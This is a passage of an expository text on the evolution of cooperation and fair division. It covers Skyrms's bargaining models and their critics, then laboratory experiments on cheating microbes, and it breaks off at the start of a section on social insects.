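Two hunters who bring down a stag together still have to divide it. The Stag Hunt leaves out this step by assigning each hunter a payoff of 3. Skyrms regards producing a surplus and dividing it as the two fundamental problems of a social contract, and he models the division with a bargaining game that goes back to Nash. Two players each demand a share of a cake without knowing the other's demand. If the demands total no more than the whole cake, each player gets what he asked for. Otherwise both get nothing. The simplest version allows three demands: modest (1/3), fair (1/2) and greedy (2/3).

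| Bargaining game | Other demands 1/3 | Other demands 1/2 | Other demands 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Demand 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Demand 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

Most people ask for half when they play the game in a laboratory. That seems the obvious choice, but it is hard to explain if the players are only doing the best they can for themselves. Two fair players are at a Nash equilibrium, but so are a greedy player and a modest one, because the modest player would get nothing by asking for more and the greedy player would get less by asking for less. If players may demand any fraction, every division of the whole cake is an equilibrium. Skyrms told Marshall that rational choice therefore does not explain the norm of splitting equally, and that evolutionary models make a lot of progress in explaining it.

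### Equal shares or a wasteful mixture

Suppose a large population plays the game in random pairs and the three demands spread according to the replicator equation. A modest player always gets 1/3. A greedy player gets 2/3 from modest partners and nothing from anyone else. A fair player gets 1/2 unless the partner is greedy.

When nearly everyone is fair, a fair player earns almost 1/2, a modest player 1/3 and a greedy player almost nothing, so the population stays fair. But a population of half modest and half greedy players is also stable. Greedy players then meet a modest partner half the time and average 1/3, the same as modest players. If greedy players become more common, they meet fewer modest partners and earn less, which restores the balance. A few fair newcomers would get 1/2 with modest partners and nothing with greedy ones, for an average of 1/4, so they would die out.

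This mixture wastes a third of the cake on average. In a quarter of the meetings two greedy players get nothing, and in another quarter two modest players leave a third of the cake uneaten. Each player averages 1/3 of the cake, but would get 1/2 if they all split it equally.

Where the population settles depends on where it starts. If all starting mixtures are equally likely, Skyrms finds that 62% of them lead to equal shares and nearly all the rest to the wasteful mixture. Finer demands add more traps. In one of them, about one player in a hundred demands 1% of the cake and the others demand 99%, so that both kinds average 1%. (Skyrms's survey gives these proportions the other way round, but greedy players would then earn far more than modest ones and multiply.)

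### What favours equal shares

Assortment helps fair players most, because two fair players share the whole cake, whereas two greedy players get nothing and two modest players waste a third. Suppose that *r*, the probability of being paired with one's own type rather than at random, is 1/5. Greedy players then meet modest partners less often, so in a mixture of the two types, both earn the same only when 5/8 of the players are modest. A fair newcomer to this mixture meets another fair player with probability 1/5 and a modest player with probability 4/5 × 5/8 = 1/2. He therefore gets half the cake in seven meetings out of ten, an average of 0.35. The other players average 1/3, so fair players spread. Skyrms shows in *Stability and Explanatory Significance of Some Simple Evolutionary Models* that they then take over from any starting mixture that includes some of them. By the same arithmetic,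 fair newcomers can spread in a mixture of greedy and modest players whenever *r* is above 1/6.

Signals have a similar effect. If players can send one of three costless signals before they bargain, and can base their demands on the signal they receive, the proportion of starting mixtures that lead to equal shares rises from 62% to over 98%. As in the Stag Hunt, the signals have no meaning at first. Skyrms reports that complicated patterns of assortment arise while the population is evolving, move it towards equality, and then disappear.

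Equal sharing also spreads when people bargain with their neighbours on a square grid and copy the one who earns the most. Greedy players do badly against each other, and modest players earn less than fair ones, so a small cluster of fair players grows until it fills the grid. Skyrms and the philosopher J. McKenzie Alexander found that this happens very quickly and for various sets of possible demands. On a grid, equal sharing spreads more reliably than stag hunting.

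Even random mistakes favour equal shares, although in the Stag Hunt they favour hunting hare. The economist Peyton Young proved that the fair population is the stochastically stable one, meaning that if mistakes are rare, a society will be in that state almost all the time over the very long run. But Skyrms accepts that a society may remain in the wasteful mixture over the medium run.

### Classes from meaningless tags

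In *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000) simulated agents who reason a little and demand 30%, 50% or 70% of a pie. Each agent remembers what its last several opponents demanded, assumes the next opponent will behave like one of them, and makes the demand with the highest expected share. Occasionally it makes a random demand instead.

When the agents all look alike, they often settle on equal shares. But they can also fall into what Axtell and colleagues call a fractious state, in which everyone is either aggressive or submissive and nobody has learned to compromise. Experience keeps them there, because an agent that has only met demands of 30% and 70% sees no reason to ask for 50% when asking for 70% would succeed exactly as often. In one run this state lasted more than a billion periods, and agents got about a quarter of a pie each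 on average.

In theory, equal sharing eventually prevails, because random demands undo the fractious state more easily than the fair one. But the waiting time grows exponentially with the number of agents and the length of their memories. With only ten agents, each remembering thirteen opponents and choosing at random one time in ten, reaching equal shares takes over 100,000 periods on average, and each agent bargains about once per period. As memories lengthen, the wait soon reaches a million periods, and Axtell and colleagues point out that no human being has time for a million interactions.

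They then gave every agent a visible tag, such as brown or blue eyes, that has nothing to do with its abilities or needs. Agents can now form different expectations about each eye colour. Suppose several blue-eyed agents happen to do well by demanding 70% from brown-eyed ones. Brown-eyed agents come to expect this and ask for 30%, since asking for more would get them nothing. Blue-eyed agents learn that brown-eyed ones give way, so they keep demanding 70%. A class system has appeared, although nobody planned it and the two groups differ only in eye colour.

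Skyrms describes one outcome in which agents share equally with their own kind and unequally with the other. If half of everyone's meetings are with each kind, the upper class averages 60% of a pie and the lower class 40%. Unlike the fractious state, this arrangement wastes nothing. Equal sharing is again more stable in the very long run, but the classes can last for a very long time before equal sharing returns.

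Classes can also form without tags if players choose whom to deal with. Greedy players do best with modest partners, so they seek them out. In Skyrms's network models, rational choice keeps these classes stable, because a modest player surrounded by greedy partners can only lose by asking for more. Imitation destabilizes the classes, because modest players see greedy ones prospering and copy them until there are no modest players left to exploit.

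Imitation does not reliably lead to equal division, even though imitators reached the better outcome in the Stag Hunt while best-reply players got stuck. Skyrms says that any of the three demands may be the last one left, depending on how fast people change partners and how fast they change strategies. If the greedy demand is the one left, everyone gets nothing. Neither imitation nor best-reply play is fairer in general, and much depends on the game and on who meets whom.

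### Possible histories and actual ones

In *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996), Skyrms suggested that the result of the bargaining models was perhaps "a beginning of an explanation of the origin of our concept of justice". Critics have asked how much this result explains.

Rosenberg and Linquist (2005), in *On the Original Contract*, object that models of this kind show only how cooperation could have arisen. They count five uses of the word "can" in a passage where Skyrms sums up how a population gets from hunting hare to hunting stag. Biologists call this a how-possible explanation, as opposed to a why-necessary explanation, which would identify the causes that were actually at work. Rosenberg and Linquist add that cooperation emerges in the models only for some values of the payoffs, the number of rounds and the degree of assortment, and that nobody has shown that our ancestors lived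 with those values for long enough.

Skyrms had already drawn much the same distinction in his reply to other critics. If an equilibrium attracts only nearby populations, he wrote, the model gives a how-possible explanation, because we seldom know where a population started. If it attracts every population, the starting point is irrelevant and the model comes close to explaining why the outcome was necessary. By this test, the bargaining game gives only a how-possible explanation when pairing is random, but much more than that with assortment. He makes his strongest claim for a different model, in which senders and receivers come to use signals consistently from almost any starting point, and he calls the emergence of meaning in that model a "moral certainty".

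But he adds the condition that the model must be the right one. Rosenberg and Linquist ask whether this condition is met. Even if an equilibrium attracts every population that plays a certain game, our ancestors may never have played that game.

The evidence Rosenberg and Linquist collect about hunting shows how hard it is to find out whether a model like Skyrms's fits early human hunting. In the model, hunters cooperate because a stag feeds them better than a hare. Yet among the Hadza, a present-day hunter-gatherer people, plant food provides more calories than big game and is more dependable. In one seven-week period, a group of about fifty obtained over thirty large animals, more than a kilogram of meat per person per day, and still lost weight. Successful hunters keep no more of the meat than anyone else, and Rosenberg and Linquist take seriously the suggestion that men hunt to impress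 potential mates. Chimpanzees hunt monkeys in groups, although a hunter uses far more energy than he gets from the meat. If early humans hunted for similar reasons, hunting would have been more a contest than a joint enterprise.

This evidence is weaker than it may sound. Rosenberg and Linquist concede that present-day hunter-gatherers may live very differently from people before farming, and that "stag hunt" may only be a name for a table of payoffs, which could also have arisen in child-rearing or irrigation. They have doubts about fair division too, and suggest that an equal split solves a problem only until farmers can store a surplus. After that, even the smallest of several unequal shares may be enough to live on.

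They hope future genetic research can provide a test. Body lice live in clothing, and by comparing their genes with those of head lice, researchers have estimated that people began to wear clothes about 72,000 years ago, a habit that left few other traces. If geneticists could date the capacities for imitation and language in a similar way, they could test Skyrms's accounts against those that require less of the players. For example, an account in which stag hunting spreads by imitation would be less plausible if people cooperated before they could imitate well.

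This objection to the models as history still holds after Skyrms's reply, but it is weaker against their use to dispute the claim that cooperation needs rational choice. Showing one route by which cooperation could arise without reasoning is enough to refute that claim, whether or not our ancestors took it. Rosenberg and Linquist themselves call the discovery of such possibilities a historically important achievement for biology.

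### How much depends on the details

Skyrms's models leave out psychology. D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, are uneasy about this. We usually explain deliberate actions by people's reasons, so they think anyone who explains such an action by its payoffs should say how those payoffs came to affect the person. A defender can answer that the details don't matter if many different processes would have led to the same result. The approach therefore relies on robustness, meaning that the result still holds when the assumptions change.

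D'Arms and colleagues closely reproduced Skyrms's results for random pairing and for assortment in their own simulation, which had a finite population and chance variation. They doubted other kinds of robustness, including whether the result with assortment would survive slight changes in the equations. Skyrms answered the doubt about the equations by proving that when *r* is 1/5, any sufficiently small change in them leaves the overall pattern of outcomes unchanged.

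He then replaced the replicator equation with a much broader class of processes, requiring only that a strategy grow when it earns more than the average, shrink when it earns less and otherwise hold steady. With *r* at 1/5, fair players still take over from every starting mixture that includes them. He described this kind of result to Marshall as really good because it holds for many adaptive dynamics.

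The proof establishes much less when pairing is random. Skyrms shows that if more than 70% of the population is fair, equal shares will follow under any process that always favours the strategy with the highest payoff. But only 9% of possible starting mixtures have that many fair players. He chose 70% as a quick illustration, so the true region is larger. The figure of 62% still depends on the replicator equation and on treating every starting mixture as equally likely. The proof also does not cover Axtell's agents, who respond to what they remember and not to current payoffs.

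Results also depend on which strategies the modeller includes. D'Arms and colleagues report Skyrms's answer that, in the bargaining game, allowing finer demands makes equal division more successful, provided that populations ending up close to equal division are counted. This answer is reasonable when every strategy is a fixed demand, but it would not cover other kinds of strategy, such as making one's demand depend on the other player's eye colour.

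The most serious difficulty is the assumption about who meets whom. The strong results need positive assortment, and D'Arms and colleagues ask why we should expect it. People who divide things usually know one another, and a greedy person who can choose partners will look for a modest one, not another greedy one. They built a model with negative assortment, which they consider more realistic, and they argue that its results undermine Skyrms's account.

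Skyrms concedes that arbitrary changes in who meets whom can alter the outcome, as they can in almost any game. He suspects that stronger assortment of the kinds D'Arms and colleagues describe would make the mixture of greedy and modest strategies unstable again, but he says only that it would be interesting to have the whole story. He also accepts that a complete explanation would need independent reasons to believe that there was enough positive assortment while the norm was evolving.

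Neighbourhoods offer one such reason, because fair players on a grid end up next to each other without anyone arranging it. *Evolutionary Explanations of Distributive Justice* (Alexander 2000) uses a model of this type to answer D'Arms and colleagues. But people can move towards partners who suit them, and when Skyrms's own network models allow this, equal sharing has no clear advantage. The reply therefore largely answers the worry about the equations but leaves the worry about partners unresolved.

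### Where the game comes from

Every result so far assumes that people face a bargaining game with these rules. In the usual version, the players submit their demands to a referee, who keeps the cake if the demands add up to more than 100%. Kitcher (1999), in *Games Social Animals Play*, asks why there would have been a referee on the savannah. Why would two hungry animals give up their food because they had demanded too much? Supervising others takes effort, so why would a third animal do it? And if it was strong enough to enforce the rule, why did it not take all the food?

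The referee is the easier part to deal with. D'Arms and colleagues suggest that the food might spoil while two animals argue over it, or that they might fight until it was no longer worth having. Both animals would then lose the food by disagreeing, even without a referee. Skyrms (1999), in *Reply to critics*, maintains that the game is quite generally significant wherever there is social exchange, and that it matters at least as much as the Prisoner's Dilemma for a theory of the social contract.

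The assumption of symmetry is harder to defend. The model gives both players the same claim and power, but Kitcher thinks that in most real encounters one animal was stronger, faster or more experienced and could take what it wanted. Bargaining makes sense only where animals have already given up settling disputes by force, and that change is a large part of what a theory of the social contract should explain. Skyrms says in his later survey that he considers only the symmetrical case and that other cases may be more interesting. He also notes that experiments with unequal positions have produced unequal divisions.

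Kitcher's alternative starts with animals of different strengths competing for too little food. Two weak animals can take food from a stronger one if their combined strength is greater. The loser then has a reason to find an ally. Alliances grow until large coalitions control the territory, and smaller alliances within them decide who gets what. Chimpanzees and bonobos live roughly this way. Kitcher admits that the mathematics is messy and he has not solved it.

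Alliances would change the payoffs in the bargaining game itself, because onlookers would prefer a partner who demands little. Suppose a weak hunter who accepts a third of the catch finds a partner for three hunts, while one who insists on half finds a partner for only one. The modest hunter ends up with the equivalent of a whole catch and the fair one with half. Modesty could then bring a larger payoff than fairness, for reasons that the payoff table leaves out. Skyrms had acknowledged in the book that coalitions may be crucial when more than two people bargain, and said he would have written a longer book if he had known of a good account of how they form. Showing that the model's results are robust doesn't answer this objection, because robustness concerns what happens once the game is fixed.

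Kitcher also doubts that the models explain a concept of justice, even if they explain equal division. In the models, a greedy newcomer to a fair population earns little and disappears. But people also resent someone who takes too much, and they distinguish what he did from things they merely dislike. The payoffs don't explain these responses. In *A Morality Evolutionary Game Theory Can Model*, Volkov replies to objections of this sort by specifying what the models should explain. He proposes a conception of morality on which moral concepts are essentially tied to emotions, and offers a computer model as a proof of concept. The objection still applies to Skyrms's own three strategies, which contain only demands and no emotions.

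## Experiments with bacteria and other microbes

An experimenter who works with microbes sets up the game herself, so she can largely avoid the question that critics raised about the bargaining models, which was whether our ancestors ever played those games. She chooses which strains go into a flask and in what proportions, whether cells stay among relatives or mix with unrelated cells, and how often they starve. Bacteria can go through more than a hundred generations in a month, and she can freeze the ancestors to compare them with their descendants later. Bacteria and yeast have no nervous system, so deliberation cannot explain their cooperation. The National Research Council's *Collective Behavior* (2015) points out that behaviour in animals with brains need not result from thinking either, and that studying brainless organisms in similar circumstances may help to show when thinking is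 not the cause.

Biologists call a strain a cheat if it contributes less than its share to a cooperative process and reproduces more as a result. The word implies no intention. In most of these experiments, the cheat is a mutant in which a gene no longer works.

### Cheats in the fruiting body

*Myxococcus xanthus* is a soil bacterium that hunts other microbes in swarms. When food runs out, tens of thousands of cells gather into a mound called a fruiting body. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* describes how only a small minority of them become spores, which can survive until food returns. The rest die or remain ordinary rod-shaped cells. The dying cells release compounds that may help others become spores. If so, their deaths are altruistic in the strict sense.

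Velicer, Kroos and Lenski (1998), in *Loss of social behaviors by Myxococcus xanthus during evolution*, studied twelve populations that had evolved for 1,000 generations in liquid, where cells have no fixed neighbours, and found that their social behaviours had decayed. In a second experiment, published in 2000, the same researchers took some of these evolved strains and three others with known mutations in developmental genes, all of which were bad at making fruiting bodies and spores when starved alone. They then starved these strains together with their ancestor, which still had all its social behaviours. According to Michigan State University's announcement, the ancestor's signals restored spore-making to various degrees, and some mutants made more spores than the ancestor did. Only the mutants that outdid the ancestor were cheats, because a strain that recovers but still makes fewer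 spores than the ancestor benefits from it without displacing it.

Cheats can have a very large advantage. *Mutation of rpoB Shifts the Nutrient Threshold Triggering Myxococcus Multicellular Development* reports an experiment in which one cheating strain made up 1% of the starting cells but about 25% of the spores. Each cheating cell therefore left, on average, roughly 33 times as many spores as each cooperator. If that ratio held for a second round, and both types grew equally well in between, cheats would make up over 90% of the spores.

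The ratio can't hold for long, because cheats need cooperators. Hoang, Franklin and colleagues (2024), in *Short-range C-signaling restricts cheating behavior during Myxococcus xanthus development*, studied a mutant that does not make a short-range signal. It cheated only if the mixture started with enough normal cells.

In 2006, Fiegna and colleagues mixed cooperators with a cheat that makes very few spores by itself, and followed the mixtures over several rounds of starvation and growth. Indiana University's *An sRNA controls a bacterium's social life* (2010) reports that the cheat produced up to 100 times as many spores as the cooperators in mixed fruiting bodies, so cooperators became scarcer each round, and that the populations crashed once cheats were common. In most of the mixtures all the bacteria died, according to Live Science's *Starving Bacteria Cooperate to Make 'Superstrain'*.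 The replicator equation does not predict these crashes, because it tracks the share of each type and ignores population size.

In one mixture, a descendant of the cheat, which the researchers named Phoenix, began to build fruiting bodies again. It outcompeted both the cheat and the original cooperators, and when grown alone it made about eight times as many spores as the cooperators did.

Yu and Velicer later worked out how a single mutation had done this. Normal cells contain a small RNA molecule, Pxr, that stops them from building fruiting bodies while food is plentiful. Starvation normally triggers a signal that lifts this block, but the cheat responded badly to the signal. The Phoenix mutation removed the block by disabling Pxr.

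Cooperation therefore returned without anyone foreseeing the crash, but the cheat had already inherited nearly everything it needed to build a fruiting body. The mutation removed an inhibition that had stopped it from doing so. Phoenix also did not need to meet other cooperators more often than by chance, because it did better than its rivals both in mixtures and alone. The mutation seems to have changed the payoff table so that building a fruiting body was advantageous in every combination of strains the researchers tried.

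### Sharing iron with relatives or strangers

Where iron is hard to get, the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* releases siderophores, molecules that bind iron so that cells can take it up. Neighbours with the right receptor can use them too, even if they make none, so siderophores are a public good. In 2004 Griffin, West and Buckling used them to test the effect of relatedness. *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, a review of research on parasites, reports that siderophore production evolved in their experiments when the strains were closely related. *War and peace*, a review of social interactions in infections, explains that experimenters vary relatedness by starting each subpopulation from one clone or several. Producers outcompete cheats, which use siderophores without making them, when there is one founding clone, but lose to them when there are several.

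Suppose, using invented numbers, that making siderophores lowers a cell's fitness by 1, and that every cell in a group gains 3 times the share of producers there. If every group descends from a single cell, each group is all producers or all cheats, so producers gain 3 − 1 = 2 and cheats gain nothing. If every group is half producers and half cheats, producers gain 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 and cheats gain 1.5. The effects of making siderophores are the same in both cases, but relatedness in Hamilton's rule is one in the first and zero in the second.

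The example assumes that groups which grow more send more cells into the next round. If every group sent the same number instead, single-clone groups of producers would gain nothing from their extra growth, and relatedness would no longer help producers. Kalathera, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) mention this difficulty in *Bottleneck size drives the evolution of cooperative traits*: competition between neighbouring relatives can cancel the benefit of helping them.

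Tight bottlenecks, in which only a small part of a population passes to the next round, are supposed to favour cooperation because they remove cheats and leave groups descended from fewer founders. Kalathera and colleagues put *Myxococcus* through ten cycles of growth in liquid, starvation on agar, and germination and hunting on a layer of *E. coli*. After each cycle they moved either 1% or 15% of the cells to the next, with four populations under each treatment. They then compared clones from one population under each treatment with the ancestor.

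| Cooperative trait | Clones from the 1% treatment | Clones from the 15% treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Making spores | As good as the ancestor | Worse |
| Growth in liquid | Better | About the same |
| Killing prey | Worse | Better in two of three clones |
| Germinating within four hours | Almost none did | Almost all did |

All four traits are cooperative in *Myxococcus*, since each works better when more cells take part. The tight bottleneck preserved or improved two of them and damaged the other two. Over two complete life cycles, clones from the looser bottleneck outcompeted the ancestor, while those from the tighter one only matched it. Kalathera and colleagues attribute the pattern to trade-offs, such as one between forming spores and germinating. In their computer model, the burden each trait places on cells also plays a role.

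This counts against treating cooperativeness as a single quantity that relatedness raises or lowers. A bacterium may have to give up cooperating in one way to do it better in another. None of this refutes the siderophore result, because even the 1% treatment passed on about 100,000 cells, far more than a single founder.

### Yeast and its free riders

Cheats don't always take over. Baker's yeast digests table sugar with an enzyme that works outside the cell membrane, and most of the resulting simple sugars drift away to other cells. Yeast without *SUC2*, the gene for the enzyme, can live on these sugars.

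Zorrilla González and Travisano (2026), in *Population density constrains coexistence of cooperative and cheating Kluyveromyces lactis*, note that producers and cheats can coexist if populations have spatial structure and producers keep some of the benefit for themselves. As an illustration, suppose that a cell's growth equals the square root of the sugar it gets. The common pool contains 1 unit of sugar if all cells are producers, and proportionally less if fewer are. Each producer also keeps an extra 0.1 unit but loses 0.1 in growth from making sugar. When producers are very rare, the pool is almost empty, so a producer grows at about 0.22 and a cheat hardly at all. When nearly all cells are producers, the extra sugar adds less growth than making it takes away, so cheats grow faster, at about 1 against 0.95. The two types grow equally fast when about 20% of the cells are producers, and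 the population settles there. This is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each type does better than the other when it is rare, as with the greedy and modest bargainers.

*Feedback between population and evolutionary dynamics* followed hundreds of yeast populations for 50 to 100 generations. Large populations with enough cooperators spiralled towards a stable mixture of cooperators and cheats. Small populations collapsed even as their share of cooperators rose, because they had too few cells to digest the sugar. Cheats hardly changed the density at which large populations settled, but they made those populations less resilient, so measuring only that density would have wrongly suggested that cheats did no harm.

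Zorrilla González and Travisano experimented with another yeast, in which cheats exploit cooperators for transport rather than food. Each day they let a culture stand for seven minutes and moved only what had sunk to the bottom into fresh medium. "Snowflake" cells stick together in clusters that sink four to five times as fast as single cells, but they grow more slowly. The cheats are a second strain that grows faster and forms no clusters of its own, but its cells can attach to Snowflakes and sink with them.

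Over fifteen transfers, or about 60 generations, the riders declined, and did so faster in diluted cultures, where they met fewer clusters. Zorrilla González and Travisano found no sign that new mutations affected the outcome. Meeting fewer partners therefore hurt the cheats without the cooperators needing to recognise or punish them. The evidence for lasting coexistence is weaker because it extrapolates from curves fitted to only fifteen days of data.

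Chance can also decide whether cooperators or cheats prevail. In *Adaptation to a new environment allows cooperators to purge cheaters stochastically*, Waite and Shou engineered yeast strains that either supplied essential nutrients or only used them, and removed every mechanism then known to control cheats. The cheats grew faster than the original cooperators, as expected. Yet cooperators quickly came to dominate some of the cultures, because they had adapted to the new environment better than the cheats had.

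*Putting theory to the test* supports the same conclusion for bacteria. Its mathematical model matched four continuously fed cultures only when the model included a faster-growing mutant in each. The mutant that fitted was a cheat in three cultures and a cooperator in the fourth. A gene for cooperation can thus spread because it happens to be in a cell with some unrelated advantage, and in a short experiment this can look as if cooperation itself were advantageous.

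### A signal that cheats can exploit

Digesting protein outside the cell is worthwhile only if many cells do it together, since one cell's enzymes would drift away to little effect. Many bacteria solve this problem by quorum sensing. Each cell releases a small signalling molecule, whose concentration rises as the population grows denser. Above a certain concentration, the molecule switches on genes for shared products such as enzymes. The concentration plays the same role as a stag hunter's belief that enough others will join the hunt, so the cells can coordinate without counting their neighbours or forming expectations about them.

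Bacteria can still exploit their neighbours when cooperation depends on sensing how many cells are present. In *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, the protein LasR detects one of the signals and switches on production of elastase, an enzyme that digests protein. A mutant without a working LasR makes no elastase but absorbs what its neighbours have digested. *RhlR-mediated cooperation in cystic fibrosis-adapted isolates of Pseudomonas aeruginosa* notes that such mutants invariably appear when researchers grow a standard laboratory strain with milk protein as its only food, and that they reach 20% to 30% of the population. Sometimes they become so common that the remaining cells no longer form a quorum, and the population collapses.

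The same study tested four strains adapted to the lungs of patients with cystic fibrosis, in which another protein, RhlR, controls elastase. Even with this different control, cheats that made no protein-digesting enzymes appeared in three of the four strains over thirty days and more than a hundred generations. In two strains they became a large share of the population, and the cultures produced fewer cells.

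The signal in Robson's secret handshake showed a stag hunter which partners would cooperate, whereas a quorum signal reflects how many cells are releasing it, including cells that will contribute nothing. A quorum signal can therefore get cooperators to act at the same time, but it can't direct the benefits to them. Coordinated timing would be enough in a Stag Hunt, because nobody gains by holding back once the others take part. For a shared enzyme, something else has to limit cheating, such as relatedness or, as *Exploring cooperation among social pathogens* suggests for *Pseudomonas*, some form of policing.

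### Poison on a plate and in a flask

The mechanisms that bring cooperators together can also favor harmful behavior. Skyrms shows this with Prisoner's Delight, a game in which each rower prefers to row whatever the other does. Two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn nothing, and when a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator earns 1 and the defector 2. Defecting is spiteful because it always lowers the defector's own payoff by 1 and its partner's by 2. It disappears under random pairing, but if everyone always meets the opposite type, it spreads because defectors earn 2 and cooperators only 1.

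Let *r* now be the difference between a cooperator's chance of meeting a cooperator and a defector's chance. The payoff gap in favour of cooperation is 1 + 2*r*, so spite spreads when *r* is below −1/2. Very small isolated groups can reach this threshold because an individual can never be its own partner. In a pair with one member of each type, each always meets the other, and the defector does better. In a group of three the two types do equally well, and in any larger group cooperators do better.

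Some *E. coli* bacteria produce a poison that kills other strains but not their own. Making the poison slows their reproduction. Skyrms reports that in laboratory experiments, a few poison-producing bacteria could not invade a population in a well-stirred beaker, but a clump of them could take over on a petri dish.

A simple calculation shows how both results can be true. Suppose poisoners grow at a rate of 0.9, and other cells grow at a rate of 1 minus half the share of poisoners around them. In a stirred flask, every cell has the same surroundings, so poisoners increase their share only if they already make up more than 20% of the population. If they are rarer, making the poison slows their own growth more than the poison slows the other cells. On a plate, a sensitive cell at the edge of a clump of poisoners has about as many poisoners as other cells around it. It grows at about 0.75, more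 slowly than the poisoners beside it, so the clump expands.

Most of a poisoner's neighbours in the clump are other poisoners, which are immune, so the poison harms only cells of the other type. For spite, this counts as negative assortment, even though cells of the same type are grouped together. In the ring of hunters, stag hunting spread when people copied others over a wider area than they interacted in. Spite does best in the reverse case, when harm reaches far and offspring stay close. Keeping cells in place therefore favours whatever gives a local group an advantage over its neighbours, which can be a poison as well as a shared enzyme, rather than cooperation in general.

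Bacteria that poison other cells may not be truly spiteful. If the dead cells leave food or space for the killer's offspring, the killing may be self-interested in the long run. Skyrms makes the same point about animals that fight harder than is good for them at the time, but win later contests more easily because of their reputation. He finds it useful to consider such behaviour both as spite and as long-term self-interest.

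### Whether a leaked enzyme counts as cooperation

The National Research Council's discussion group doubted that "cooperation" is the right word for any of this. A bacterium might release a compound simply because too much has built up inside it, and other cells might happen to find it useful. The group also described toxic algae that band together and kill larger prey as their numbers grow, although each cell may only be heading for food. It preferred to speak of "coordination", by which it meant local interactions in which individuals exchange information and respond. (That is broader than matching one's action to other people's.)

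West, Griffin and Gardner's definition excludes accidental benefits, so releasing siderophores counts as cooperation only if the benefit to others helps explain why bacteria make them. If a cell released siderophores only to get rid of a surplus, a mutant that stopped releasing them would do worse in any group. But such mutants outcompete producers in mixed groups. Release must therefore reduce a producer's fitness there by more than its private gain makes up for, and producers win only when most of their neighbours are also producers. This is good evidence that production persists partly because it benefits other cells.

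Each case needs its own evidence, though, because one molecule may do several things. Schiessl, Janssen and colleagues (2017) point out in *Magnitude and Mechanism of Siderophore-Mediated Competition at Low Iron Solubility* that siderophores can also harm competitors by locking up iron in a form they cannot use. The same secretion could therefore help relatives and harm unrelated microbes.

By this test, the riding yeast and the Snowflakes are not cooperating. The Snowflakes gain no detectable benefit from the riders, and nothing suggests that clusters evolved because they carry riders. The clusters benefit the riders incidentally, as elephant dung benefits a beetle.

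Leakage can also turn into something more like exchange. According to the Black Queen hypothesis, cells benefit from losing the ability to make a product that takes a lot of resources to make when others nearby already leak it. *Influence of cell–cell distance on the ecology and evolution of microbial communities*, a 2026 review, explains that if several mutants each lose a different ability, they may come to depend on one another, especially when they live close together. The result resembles a division of labour, but it is cooperation in the sense used here only if selection then maintains the supply because it benefits others.

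### Cheats outside the laboratory

A mutant's spread in a flask may be an artifact of the experimental setup. Researchers choose the strains, put them in close contact and often supply a food that the microbes can't use without the shared product.

Natural populations contain non-contributors. *Social selection within aggregative multicellular development drives morphological evolution* reports that wild fruiting bodies include *Myxococcus* strains with severe defects, some of which cheat their groupmates. In *Siderophore cheating and cheating resistance shape competition for iron*, Butaitė, Baumgartner and colleagues (2017) found that many soil and pond communities included *Pseudomonas* that made little or none of the siderophore pyoverdine. These non-producers had genes for several kinds of pyoverdine receptor, so they could take up versions that other strains made. Producers made different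 versions of pyoverdine, which protected them from non-producers without the matching receptor. Butaitė and colleagues infer that selection favours both cheating and resistance to it.

Cheats may do less well among diverse natural strains than in most laboratory mixtures. In *Allopatric divergence of cooperators confers cheating resistance*, Schaal, Yu and colleagues paired a *Myxococcus* mutant that cheats on its own laboratory ancestor with natural isolates of cooperators from elsewhere, and it failed to cheat on any of them. A mutation that makes a strain a cheat in one group may simply make it defective in another. *Myxococcus* cooperators can also evolve to suppress cheats, according to Infection Control Today's *Policing stops cheaters*.

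But relatedness may matter less in nature. O'Brien, Hesse and colleagues (2018), in *No effect of intraspecific relatedness on public goods cooperation*, argue that relatedness within a species makes less difference when several species share a public good. They tested this with strains of *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* in a complex community and found no effect of relatedness on siderophore production. Although relatedness can affect cooperation in single-species cultures, soil bacteria may seldom live in conditions where it determines whether they cooperate.

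Even so, the *Pseudomonas* and yeast cultures are real populations in which contributions that use up a cell's own resources persist without any reasoning. The laboratory results alone can't show how often the same causes operate in soil, ponds or lungs.

### What foresight would change

Cheats might still destroy their populations even if they could see the crash coming. Suppose each member of a group can pay 1 to add 3 to a common fund that everyone shares equally. In a pair, a contributor gets 1.5 back, so she has a selfish reason to contribute. In a group of ten thousand, she gets back 0.0003. Even if the group is heading for ruin, her contribution will hardly delay it, and she would still save 1 by withholding it. She therefore has no selfish reason to be the first to stop cheating, even though she has every reason to want the others to stop.

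Foresight is useful when agents can do more than choose whether to contribute. They might agree on penalties before the group collapses, or leave for a smaller group. Microbes can evolve comparable defences, but selection cannot favour a defence because it would prevent a future crash. Phoenix appeared only after its ancestors had begun to destroy the population they lived in, and most of the other mixtures produced no such strain. An experimenter can lose most of her flasks and still find a survivor in one of them, but people who all depend on the same fishery or government have no other to fall back on if it fails.

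## Studies of ants, bees and wasps

A honeybee worker cannot mate or found a colony of her own, so any genes she passes on must come through one hive of up to 50,000 bees. The hive faces two problems, which insects handle in quite different ways. It has to keep its members from profiting at one another's expense, and it has to make decisions that affect them all, such as where to live. The first problem involves a conflict of interest, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The second is closer to coordination, because a swarm that splits between two homes does worse than one that settles in either.

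### When a worker should destroy an egg

In ants, bees and wasps, fertilised eggs develop into females and unfertilised eggs into males, so males have no father. Workers in most species cannot mate, but they still have ovaries, so they can have sons.

A worker's genetic interest in a male depends on how likely he is to carry a copy of any given gene of hers. The chance is 1/2 for her own son and 1/4 for her brother, a son of the queen. It is 1/4 for the brother because half of the worker's genes came from the queen, and he has a 1/2 chance of inheriting each of those.

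The chance that a worker's nephew carries a copy of a given gene of hers depends on whether his mother is her full sister or her half-sister. A male has only one set of genes and passes all of it on in every sperm, so full sisters share all the genes they got from their father (1/2 of their total) and half of those they got from their mother (another 1/4), or 3/4 altogether. Half-sisters with different fathers share only the 1/4 from their mother. Either kind of sister passes half her genes to her son, so the chance is 3/8 for a full sister's son and 1/8 for a half-sister's.

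If the queen mates equally with *k* males, a fellow worker is a full sister with probability 1/*k*. The average relatedness to another worker's son is then:

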